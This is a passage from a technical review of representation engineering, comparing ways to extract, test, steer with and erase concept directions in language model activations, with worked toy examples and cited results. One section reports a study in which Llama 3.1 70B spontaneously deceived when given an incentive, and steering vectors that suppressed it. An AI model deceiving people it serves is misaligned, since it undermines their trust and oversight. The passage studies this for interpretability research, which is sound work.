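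**Logistic regression** gives each activation a probability p = σ(w · h + b) of being positive. With y = 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, training minimizes

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

added up over all examples, and w is the direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that if w starts at zero, the first training step moves it in exactly the direction of the mean difference. Later steps can move it away, since they give more weight to examples that the classifier still gets wrong or is unsure about.

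**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) looks for a direction along which the classes are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. It maximizes

(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw), which gives w = Σ⁻¹δ

up to length. Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activation varies within a class and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they analyze recordings from many neurons. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) contrasts PCA, which maximizes total variance and ignores class labels, with LDA, which uses the labels to maximize separation between the classes.

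### Why PCA needs some signs flipped

Suppose four pairs give these differences, where the first number reflects the concept and the second is a nuisance:

(2, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (2, −0.5)

The mean difference is (2, 0), which is what the researcher wants. PCA begins by subtracting that mean, leaving

(0, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5), (0, −0.5)

All the remaining variation is in the second number, so PCA returns (0, 1). The concept was the same in every pair, so subtracting the average removed it completely.

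LAT's alternating signs prevent this. Flipping the first and third differences gives

(−2, −0.5), (2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, −0.5)

These average to zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. The squares of the first numbers now add up to 16 and those of the second numbers to 1, and PCA returns (1, 0). The flips do no harm because PCA treats an arrow and its reverse as the same line.

But the flips don't help when the nuisance is larger than the concept. If the second numbers grow from 0.5 to 3, their squares add up to 36, and PCA returns (0, 1). Scaling each difference to length one wouldn't change that, since all four have the same length. The mean difference is still (2, 0), because the nuisance is positive in two pairs and negative in the other two.

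K-means has the same weakness. Suppose each pair is symmetric around zero, so that a difference of (2, 3) comes from the activations (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). Splitting the activations by concept leaves a total squared distance of 18, compared with 8 when they are split by nuisance.

| Calculation | Result when the nuisance is 0.5 | Result when the nuisance is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
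| PCA on the original differences | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| PCA after flipping two signs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Two-cluster K-means | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |

*EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, includes a version of PCA that doesn't depend on which pairs are flipped. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, which leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. Each halved difference then appears once with each sign, so the average is always zero.

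The framework then uses labels to set the arrow's sign. Anyone who has a label for every pair could calculate the mean difference instead.

### Why a good classifier may steer badly

Now suppose that negative activations average (0, 0) and positive ones average (1, 0), so the classes differ only in the first number. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, perhaps because longer texts raise both. Then

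Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −0.9)/0.19 ≈ (5.26, −4.74)

LDA gives the second number a large negative weight even though its average is the same in both classes. This helps classification because the second number is a fairly good measure of the noise in the first, so subtracting most of it cancels that noise. If the activations follow a bell curve, the AUROC rises from 0.76 with the mean difference to 0.95 with LDA.

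Steering with the LDA vector has the side effect of changing the second number. Scaled to raise the first number by 1, the vector is (1, −0.9), so it moves an average negative activation to (1, −0.9) instead of to the positive average at (1, 0). Among positive activations whose first number is 1, the second has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so −0.9 is roughly two standard deviations from the mean. The model may rarely encounter such an activation, and its response could be hard to predict.

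Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same problem for logistic regression. If another feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, the classifier turns away from that feature to reduce interference. They propose the *mass-mean probe*, which uses the mean difference as the candidate truth direction and has two scoring rules:

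- p = σ(δ · h) for data of a different kind
- p = σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹h) for data of the same kind

The activations are centered first. The second rule is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and logistic regression provably finds the same direction if it has unlimited data and both classes have the same covariance. The correction by Σ⁻¹ depends on noise patterns that may differ in new data, which is a good reason to omit it there.

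Researchers tested steering by giving Llama 2 models statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asking whether each was TRUE or FALSE. They added or subtracted vectors near the end of each statement. An effect of 0 means the vector did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse.

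| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Which number is larger | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Which number is larger | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
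| Likely or unlikely text, not factual | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely or unlikely text, not factual | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Across all the training sets of true and false statements, the mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy would not have predicted this.

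But part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would change its own probe's output to match that of the average true statement. Under this rule, a classifier's vector is shorter than the mean difference unless the two point the same way. In the toy example, the LDA vector would be about (0.55, −0.50), which covers 55% of the distance between the classes along the first axis.

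The last two rows of the table are a further reason for caution. The training text in those rows had nothing to do with facts and differed only in how likely its final token was, yet its mean difference changed the models' verdicts a lot. Likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a vector can change the verdict without representing truth itself.

### A worst-case argument

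In EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post from a nonprofit research group, Nora Belrose gives a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference. The researcher's labels may not match the concept that the model uses. For example, the labels might mark true statements while the model keeps track of what most people believe. Suppose the model calculates its own concept from the activation with a linear formula,

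η(h) = β · h + α

where the researcher doesn't know β. Belrose assumes only that η predicts the researcher's labels better than giving every example the same score would, judged by any of the usual loss functions for classification.

β · δ must therefore be positive. Otherwise η would be no higher on average for the positive examples than for the negative ones, and replacing all its scores with their overall average would predict the labels at least as well, which contradicts the assumption. Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β · δ > 0 meets the assumption after suitable scaling and with a suitable α, so every such β is consistent with the labels.

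Adding a vector u to the activation changes η by β · u. This change is positive for every permitted β if u is the mean difference, but if u points in any other direction, some permitted β makes it negative. In the toy example, β = (1, 2) is permitted because β · δ = 1. Adding the LDA vector (1, −0.9) would then change η by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, moving the model away from the concept.

This guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, which could be close to zero. The guarantee also requires the model to use the concept linearly, but the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. The worst case may also be unrealistic, because a model that had learned to cancel noise as LDA does would respond more strongly to the LDA direction, given vectors of equal length. Belrose notes that the problem is trivial if β is known, because the best direction is then β itself. EleutherAI's follow-up post,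 *oracle leace*, gives a similar result for removing a yes-or-no concept from activations.

### Testing the methods side by side

Im and Li argue more directly for the mean difference. They define the best steering vector as the one that minimizes the average squared distance between each steered negative activation and its positive partner, and prove that the mean difference does this. But an average always minimizes squared distance, so their argument depends on the assumption that squared distance between activations is a good measure of how differently the model will behave, which the theorem can't establish.

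Their experiments are more informative. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model toward seven behaviors, including refusal and wealth-seeking, using vectors from the same layer. For the multiple-choice questions, they picked each vector's strength on validation data. For written answers, GPT-4 rated how well each reply matched the behavior, and the result is the difference between the ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted. The table averages their results over the seven behaviors.

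| Calculation | Probability of the target answer | Difference in rating, written answers | Change in probability when the model already favored the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71.1% | 1.09 | −27.4 points |
| PCA on differences | 53.0% | −0.05 | −5.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 56.2% | 1.65 | +7.6 points |

On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference did best for all seven behaviors. On written answers, the mean difference did best for four behaviors and logistic regression did best for the other three. Logistic regression has the higher average on written answers mainly because of one behavior, willingness to accept correction, where logistic regression's difference was 7.58.

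The last column shows a serious side effect. When the model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference made that answer less likely for all seven behaviors. Im and Li point out that the vector is meant to turn negative activations into positive ones, so nothing in the calculation protects activations that are already positive. Steering only when a reading suggests it's necessary might avoid much of this harm.

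The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA because Im and Li's formula applies it to positive-minus-negative differences without flipping any signs, the version that fails in the worked example. They note that if every difference were identical, PCA would have no variation to work with. In that case, PCA with the sign flips of Zou and colleagues would recover the shared difference perfectly. If Im and Li's code follows their formula, the missing flips may partly explain PCA's poor results.

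The vectors also differ in length. The PCA vector has length one, the logistic regression vector is as long as the standard deviation of the activations along it, and the mean difference is not rescaled. Im and Li multiplied each vector by at most 3, and they attribute logistic regression's weaker results partly to its short vector. A test with vectors of equal length would show how much of the mean difference's advantage comes from its direction.

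### When the pairs disagree

The mean difference was (2, 0) in both versions of the earlier example, though the individual differences lay close to it in one and far from it in the other. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measure this with the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean:

agreementᵢ = (dᵢ · δ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖δ‖)

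With a nuisance of 0.5, every pair's agreement is 0.97. With a nuisance of 3, it drops to 0.55.

Across 36 multiple-choice datasets tested on the same Llama 2 chat model, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer answers the wrong way when agreement between pairs was higher. About a third of all answers moved away from the intended behavior, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Low agreement suggests that the pairs share no single direction. If so, a better formula for finding one is unlikely to help much. Agreement is worth checking before steering because it takes almost no extra work to calculate, but the evidence comes from one small model and one type of question.

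The link Braun found between class separation and reliable steering doesn't depend on how the direction is calculated. It also held when he measured separation along directions from LDA and logistic regression.

Sample size also affects how stable the direction is. Braun and colleagues found that mean differences for the same behavior varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples. With 200 to 500 examples, they were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. LAT usually uses smaller samples than that.

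Even stable vectors can depend on how the prompts are written. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer itself. Vectors computed from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found *the* direction for a behavior.

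### Choosing a method

For steering, the mean difference is the best default when labels are available. It has a natural length, needs no training, and has done well in most direct comparisons. PCA makes more sense when nobody knows which text in each pair has more of the concept, as with two unranked scenarios. When the researcher knows which instruction produced each activation, PCA discards useful information. K-means doesn't even need pairs, but it's reasonable only if the concept is likely to be the biggest difference in the data.

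For reading, logistic regression and LDA are usually worth trying if there are plenty of labelled examples and the new texts will resemble them. LDA needs the most data. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Σ has about 13 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than the 5,120 dimensions it has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to its diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As λ grows, the direction moves toward the mean difference. In the toy example, λ = 1 changes it from (1, −0.9) to (1, −0.45), after scaling the first number to 1.

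It is consistent to use one vector to read and another to steer. In Burns's thought experiment about stretched activations, a mean difference calculated after the stretching would steer the model exactly as before, and LDA would give each text the same score as before. The stretching would change both the scores from a plain dot product with the mean difference and the effect of adding the LDA vector.

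No method is clearly best on new kinds of text. Marks and Tegmark found that the mean difference generalized about as well as logistic regression in the larger Llama 2 models but worse in the 7B model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the mean difference, logistic regression and LDA as truth probes for Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They tested transfer between five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, and chose logistic regression. They had about 1,200 examples for most kinds and 4,000 for ethics, far more than a typical LAT experiment uses.

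Ying and colleagues also found a better way to tell whether two directions will give similar readings. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, although their activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They weight the comparison by Σₜ, the covariance of the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣₜb / √(aᵀΣₜa × bᵀΣₜb)

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two estimators can therefore produce quite different directions that still rank new texts in almost the same order.

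## How can a reading vector be shown to track its concept?

A vector that separates happy texts from sad ones may track happiness or something that usually accompanies it, and the model may not use the vector at all. Zou and colleagues describe four kinds of experiment that can help tell these cases apart.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Scores new texts with the vector and compares the scores with labels | The activations contain information that goes with the concept |
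| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the vector while the model runs | Changing the activations in this way changes the model's behavior |
| Termination | Removes the vector's component from the activations | The model needs that component (necessity) |
| Recovery | Removes the whole concept, then puts back only the vector's component | That component is enough (sufficiency) |

*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* compares termination to lesion studies in neuroscience, and recovery to rescue experiments in genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then restore it to see whether the defect disappears. Termination tests necessity and recovery tests sufficiency. Something can be sufficient without being necessary. In a hospital with mains electricity and a backup generator, either supply is enough to keep the lights on, so neither is necessary.

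### Adding, amplifying and removing

Zou and colleagues use three operations to change an activation R with a reading vector v:

- **Linear combination:** R′ = R ± v
- **Piecewise operation:** R′ = R + sign(Rᵀv)v
- **Projection:** R′ = R − (Rᵀv / ‖v‖²)v

In the first two, the researcher can multiply v by a coefficient to make the effect stronger or weaker. With v = (2, 0), the operations do this to two activations:

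| Activation | Score | Adding v | Piecewise | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−3, 1) | −6 | (−1, 1) | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding v moves both activations in the same direction. The piecewise operation moves each one further toward the side it was already on, so it amplifies whatever the model has represented.

Projection gives every activation a score of zero. The vector's own score is therefore useless for checking whether the model has lost the concept, and the researcher needs another measure, such as the model's answers. Zero may not be neutral either. In the first toy example in this report, the midpoint between the happy and sad texts was 4, so projection would leave every text on the sad side. Subtracting an average activation m before measuring the component avoids this:

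R′ = R − ((R − m)ᵀv / ‖v‖²)v

### Five vectors for utility

Zou and colleagues used the utility scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for every test except recovery. They computed the direction in five ways: mean difference, logistic regression, K-means, PCA (on the activations themselves, not on paired differences) and "prompt difference" (the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate").

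The correlation test used each vector to classify scenarios from the test set. The manipulation test cut 250 test scenarios off in the middle and had the model write 40 more tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment model scored both continuations, and the test measured how often the continuation with the vector added scored higher. The termination test projected the vector out and measured the drop in accuracy.

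Logistic regression predicted utility best, but adding or subtracting its vector barely changed what the model wrote. The prompt difference did well at prediction and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA and K-means had clear effects in all three tests (prediction, manipulation and removal), and the mean difference did best overall.

The logistic regression result shows why prediction alone is weak evidence that a vector tracks its concept, and it fits the earlier point that a good classifier may steer badly. But the result comes from one model and one concept. In Im and Li's later comparison, logistic regression changed written answers more, on average, than the mean difference did.

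The manipulation test is also easier to pass than it looks. Sentiment is only a proxy for utility, since "Everyone at my father's funeral was wonderful" has a positive tone but describes a bad day. The prompt difference, a vector made from "Love" and "Hate", may have had an unfair advantage because it could raise the sentiment score just by adding affectionate words. The test also compares adding a vector with subtracting it, not with leaving the model unchanged, so a vector that works in only one direction can still pass.

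### What can go wrong with steering

A vector can detect a concept well but steer the model in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed mean-difference vectors from the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts, including myopia and willingness to accept correction. Some of these vectors separated positive from negative texts well, but reliably suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted.

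Torop and colleagues identify these inverted vectors by steering at a range of strengths, leaving out those that damage the text. Suppose the average concept scores are 60, 55, 50, 42 and 35 at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The inverted effect is the difference between the highest score with the vector subtracted (60) and the lowest score with it added (35), which is 25. They also calculate the rank correlation between strength and score, which is −1 here because the score falls at every step.

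When Torop and colleagues added an inverted vector, later heads that also detected the concept responded as if it were absent. They treat this as a symptom rather than an explanation, but it let them predict the right sign without generating any text. Correcting the signs improved Kenneth Li's inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. Researchers who use labels to choose a vector's sign for reading therefore still need to check which sign works for steering.

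Another problem is that adding almost any vector disturbs the model somewhat. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, then reran those where the model had made something up while subtracting a deception vector. A vector from instructed deception made 96.55% of the answers honest, and one from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest. But six random vectors also made 35% of the answers honest on average.

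Steering may not have caused all of that 35%. If a model's output is partly random, some deceptive answers will become honest on a second run, so it's worth also generating the answers again without a vector. Luikham's sample was also small (the percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios), though the gap between real and random vectors is large.

A random vector is a fairly weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any given direction, including the few along which activations vary most, so a vector computed from real texts may affect the model more, whatever its subject. Stricter controls are a vector for an unrelated concept or the mean difference recomputed after shuffling the positive and negative labels. All the vectors should have the same length.

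Even a vector that beats these controls may work for an unintended reason, either a confound in its training texts or overlap with other concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. If their vectors have length one and are 120 degrees apart, adding one lowers the score on each of the others by 0.5. Because of such overlap, a vector might make a model seem more cheerful by making it less cautious.

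The result of a steering test also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models as the models answered questionnaires about risk and performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of extracting the vector and found that the directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behavior. A researcher who used only the questionnaire could conclude that a vector controls risk-taking when it mostly controls how the model describes itself.

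### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about manipulation tests. Hewitt trained a single vector v₁ and four multipliers, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v₁ steered a language model toward one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, while α₂v₁, α₃v₁ and α₄v₁ each steered it toward a different one. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task, but adding their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

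Making a concept vector longer may not produce more of the same concept, and adding two vectors may not combine their concepts, although both are commonly assumed. This is because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. For example, one neuron might switch on when the score along v₁ passes 2, and another might switch on at 5 and cancel the first one's effect. A strength of 3 would then produce different behavior from a strength of 6.

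If the same direction can produce four behaviors, then producing negative text with it at one strength doesn't show that it stands for negativity. This is a serious problem for any study that tests only one strength. But Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with this property, and a search through thousands of dimensions can find very unusual vectors. His experiments don't show that mean differences or LAT vectors behave this way.

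Hewitt anticipates the objection that a mean difference is more natural than a trained vector. He sees no reason to think so, says the trained vector steers better, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. One could reply that a reading vector must also predict the concept in new texts, which his vectors did not have to do. This reply is incomplete because Torop's inverted vectors predicted well and still steered the wrong way.

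Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and argues only that researchers shouldn't rely on linearity. His result concerns what happens when someone adds the vector at four different strengths, so it doesn't affect the correlation test, which checks whether a dot product predicts a concept in new texts.

### Removing the whole concept

Termination tests can miss a representation that the model normally uses. If the model encodes pleasantness in two places, for example, removing one may change nothing. Such redundancy seems plausible, since jacob g w, a LessWrong author, reported finding multiple steering vectors in one language model that produced very similar behavior. It could also explain why removing the prompt difference had so little effect on utility.

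*Amnesic probing*, introduced by Yanai Elazar and colleagues in 2021, is meant to remove everything a linear classifier could use to recover a property. Its original version trains a classifier, projects out the direction it found, and repeats until new classifiers fail. So many projections may also destroy unrelated information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared this with two gentler methods on BERT, an older language model. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, the average activation for that class minus the average for all the others. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, aims to remove all linear information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words after each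 method removed grammatical information. The original accuracy was 94.12%, and the figures in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions.

| Removed property | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (41 classes) | 8.74% (4.67%) | 79.49% (93.98%) | 86.82% (93.71%) |
| Detailed part of speech (45) | 14.60% (4.86%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 70.96% (94.01%) |
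| Broad part of speech (12) | 72.95% (90.21%) | 86.87% (94.05%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

For the first two properties, repeated projection did less damage than the random control, so the huge drop it caused is not evidence about grammar. Repeated projection used 779 projections for syntactic role, but an activation in the standard version of BERT has only 768 numbers, so a random control of that size erases almost everything. With mean projection and LEACE, the random control had little effect and removing the property had a clear effect, which is good evidence that BERT uses the property.

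For a yes-or-no concept, mean projection removes the mean difference δ, which makes the two classes' averages equal. By the argument from Belrose in the previous section, no linear predictor can then do better than giving every example the same score, judged by the usual loss functions. LEACE also moves each activation along δ, but by a different amount:

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Here m is the average activation and Σ is the within-class covariance. In the previous section's example, where δ = (1, 0) and the two numbers shared a lot of noise, plain projection turns the activation (2, 1) into (0, 1). If the classes are the same size, LEACE turns it into (1.4, 1), because most of the high first number is noise that the second number shares.

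That difference probably explains part of the table. After either method, a new classifier identified syntactic roles with 14.33% accuracy, not far above the 11.44% from always guessing the most common role. The extra 7 points that BERT lost under mean projection therefore likely come from damage to other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying mean projection first, since it takes less computation and gave similar results.

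Neither method guarantees the removal of nonlinear information, so a model that loses no performance may still be using the concept in another form. A drop in performance can also be ambiguous. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that if removing property A and removing property B have the same effect on behavior, the test can't show which property was responsible.

### Putting it back

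A recovery test always succeeds if the researcher projects out the reading vector v and then restores the same component at the same place, because this recreates the original activation whatever v represents. This is why Zou and colleagues specify that the concept must first be removed completely. The test is informative only if the researcher removes more than v's component, for instance by erasing the concept at several layers, and then restores that component alone.

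Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the information differently, by giving BERT the correct grammatical labels. For syntactic role, accuracy rose to 96.75% after mean projection and 96.58% after LEACE, but only to 87.06% after repeated projection, which must have destroyed other information too. The two higher figures exceed the original 94.12%, so the labels added more information than the erasure removed. The test also required a change to the model that by itself lowered accuracy, to 0.24% for mean projection. The result supports the claim that the gentler methods are more precise, but it doesn't show that any particular direction is sufficient.

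A more practical test of sufficiency is *activation patching*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes for probes. The researcher runs the model on text A, takes the component along v, and inserts it while the model processes text B:

h_B′ = h_B + ((h_A − h_B)ᵀv / ‖v‖²)v

If A is a pleasant scenario and B an unpleasant one, the model should judge B to be pleasant after patching. Patching gives B a score that occurs in a real text, whereas adding an arbitrary multiple of v may not, so patching is less likely to produce a strange response like those in Hewitt's experiments.

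Recovery tests seem to be rare in representation engineering, though nobody appears to have counted them. Zou and colleagues left recovery out of their utility comparison and say they rely mostly on correlation and manipulation. Wehner and colleagues present steering as the way to verify a representation's causal role, and their survey excludes activation patching. Most claims about concept directions therefore rest on evidence that the directions predict and steer, with much less evidence about whether they are necessary or sufficient.

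### A protocol for testing a vector

1. **Fix the choices.** Choose the layer, token and calculation on validation examples, then set aside new texts for everything below. Repeat the extraction on several samples.
2. **Test the reading.** Report the AUROC on similar texts, on a different kind of text, and on examples that reverse the most likely confounds.
3. **Steer at several strengths.** Use at least three in each direction, as well as zero. The outcome should rise steadily with the strength for as long as the text stays coherent.
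4. **Run the controls.** Repeat the steering with several random vectors, several shuffled-label vectors and one for an unrelated concept, all of the same length.
5. **Check the judge.** Compare its ratings with human ones. Luikham labelled 120 replies by hand and found that his AI judge agreed on 85% for fabrication and 82% for omission. Where possible, measure what the model does as well as what it says.
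6. **Measure side effects.** *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that steering often makes models significantly worse at other tasks. It recommends small versions of standard benchmarks, and checking whether the model has become worse at predicting high-quality text.
7. **Erase the concept.** Use mean projection or LEACE, and confirm that a newly trained classifier can no longer find the concept. Compare the loss of performance with that from removing random directions, and check an unrelated task. If nothing changes, try erasing at more layers before concluding that the model doesn't need the concept.
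8. **Patch the component.** Swap it between texts that differ in the concept, then between texts that don't. Only the first swap should change the model's judgment.

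## Do reading vectors detect concepts better than probes or prompting?

A researcher can detect a concept in a text by scoring a model's activations on the text with a reading vector or a trained probe, or by asking a language model whether the concept is present. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares all three on the same data.

### The AxBench comparison

The benchmark covers 500 concepts in each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from 2024. A typical concept is "terms related to programming errors and error handling". Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. A positive example pairs an instruction with a reply that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote to include the concept. An ordinary negative pairs an instruction with Gemma's own reply. The test data also include hard negatives,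 in which gpt-4o-mini used a related word in another sense. For a biology concept, for example, "cell" might appear in a text about prisons.

The activation methods score every token. Wu and colleagues define a passage's score as the highest token score, but in their results section they describe taking the mean. The choice can change how passages rank. If one token in a 100-token passage scores 10 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.1. A passage where every token scores 1 would rank lower by the maximum but higher by the mean.

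| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average AUROC | F1, rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.73 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.48 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 | – |
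| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.53 |
| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.28 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 | 0.11 |

"Prompting" means that gpt-4o-mini read the passage and rated the concept's presence from 0 to 2. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, rank-1 representation finetuning, which trains one vector w to detect and steer at once. A token's score is h · w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method changes each activation to

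h′ = h + (average of the k highest token scores) × w

and adjusts w so that the model finds the positive replies more probable, with a penalty on the scores of the other tokens.

The AUROCs of the mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 don't differ significantly, so the mean difference, which is a single subtraction, did as well as the trained methods. But the bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words and uses no activations, scored less than 0.03 lower, so many of the concepts can evidently be detected from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list, which came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, leans toward such concepts.

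The scores may be confounded by which model wrote each text. Gpt-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so any trained method could score well partly by distinguishing the two models' writing. Gpt-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, so they would expose this problem, but there are few of them. In a ten-concept version that Balasubramanian and Feizi used, each concept had 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and 2 to 8 hard negatives. A method that was perfect on the ordinary negatives and no better than chance on the hard ones would have an AUROC of about 0.94, the same as the top methods in the table.

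The last column averages the F1 scores from the four settings in a test with 3,600 extra negatives, where only about 1% of the texts contain the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the detector flags). For example, a detector that finds 30 of 36 positives and wrongly flags 36 negatives has a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.59. Prompting nearly matches the mean difference on AUROC but does far worse on F1 in this test. A likely reason is that a rating of 0, 1 or 2 allows only two useful cutoffs, while a vector's scores allow many more. A finer rating scale might close much of the gap.

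AxBench also tested steering, where prompting scored highest by a wide margin. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency, prompting averaged 0.894, ReFT-r1 0.543, the mean difference 0.239, LAT 0.127 and the probe 0.098. This result conflicts with Wehner and colleagues' conclusion that representation engineering tends to control models better than prompting does.

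### Was LAT's entry a fair test?

LAT's low average of 0.712 in AxBench comes from a version that leaves out most of what Zou and colleagues designed. Wu and colleagues took the activations of all tokens in the training texts, paired them at random, scaled each pair's difference to length one and ran PCA on the results. One difference might be between a comma in a recipe and "Paris" in a travel guide. If half of the tokens come from positive texts, about half of the pairs will have both tokens from the same class and so won't contrast the concept.

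Zou and colleagues also sometimes pair stimuli at random, but only after putting each one into the task template. AxBench doesn't prompt Gemma to consider the concept, and the largest differences between random tokens are probably in grammar or topic.

Two smaller departures from the original method may also have lowered LAT's scores. AxBench fixes the layers, whereas Zou and colleagues choose one using validation examples. AxBench's description of LAT also includes no step for setting the vector's sign. If the code has none either, some vectors may point the wrong way, which would turn an AUROC of 0.9, for example, into 0.1.

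The result therefore shows how PCA performs on unprompted text, but is little evidence of how LAT performs with its template. Testing the original method would take more computation because the template names the concept. With 500 concepts, the model would have to process each passage 500 times, whereas mean-difference vectors need only one plain run, whose activations can be scored against all 500 vectors. Prompting is the natural baseline for LAT, since once the model has processed a question about the concept, a researcher could just read its answer.

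### LAT against few-shot prompting

Zou and colleagues made that comparison on five multiple-choice benchmarks, using Llama 2 models from 2023. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several solved questions before the new one. LAT used the same number of examples, from 3 to 25 depending on the benchmark, to extract a direction for correctness, then chose the answer with the highest score. Each cell gives the few-shot accuracy, then LAT's, in percent.

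| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 45.4 / 54.7 | 48.2 / 60.4 | 51.6 / 62.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.8 / 62.6 | 67.3 / 68.3 | 78.5 / 75.1 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.1 / 80.3 | 84.9 / 86.3 | 88.7 / 92.6 |
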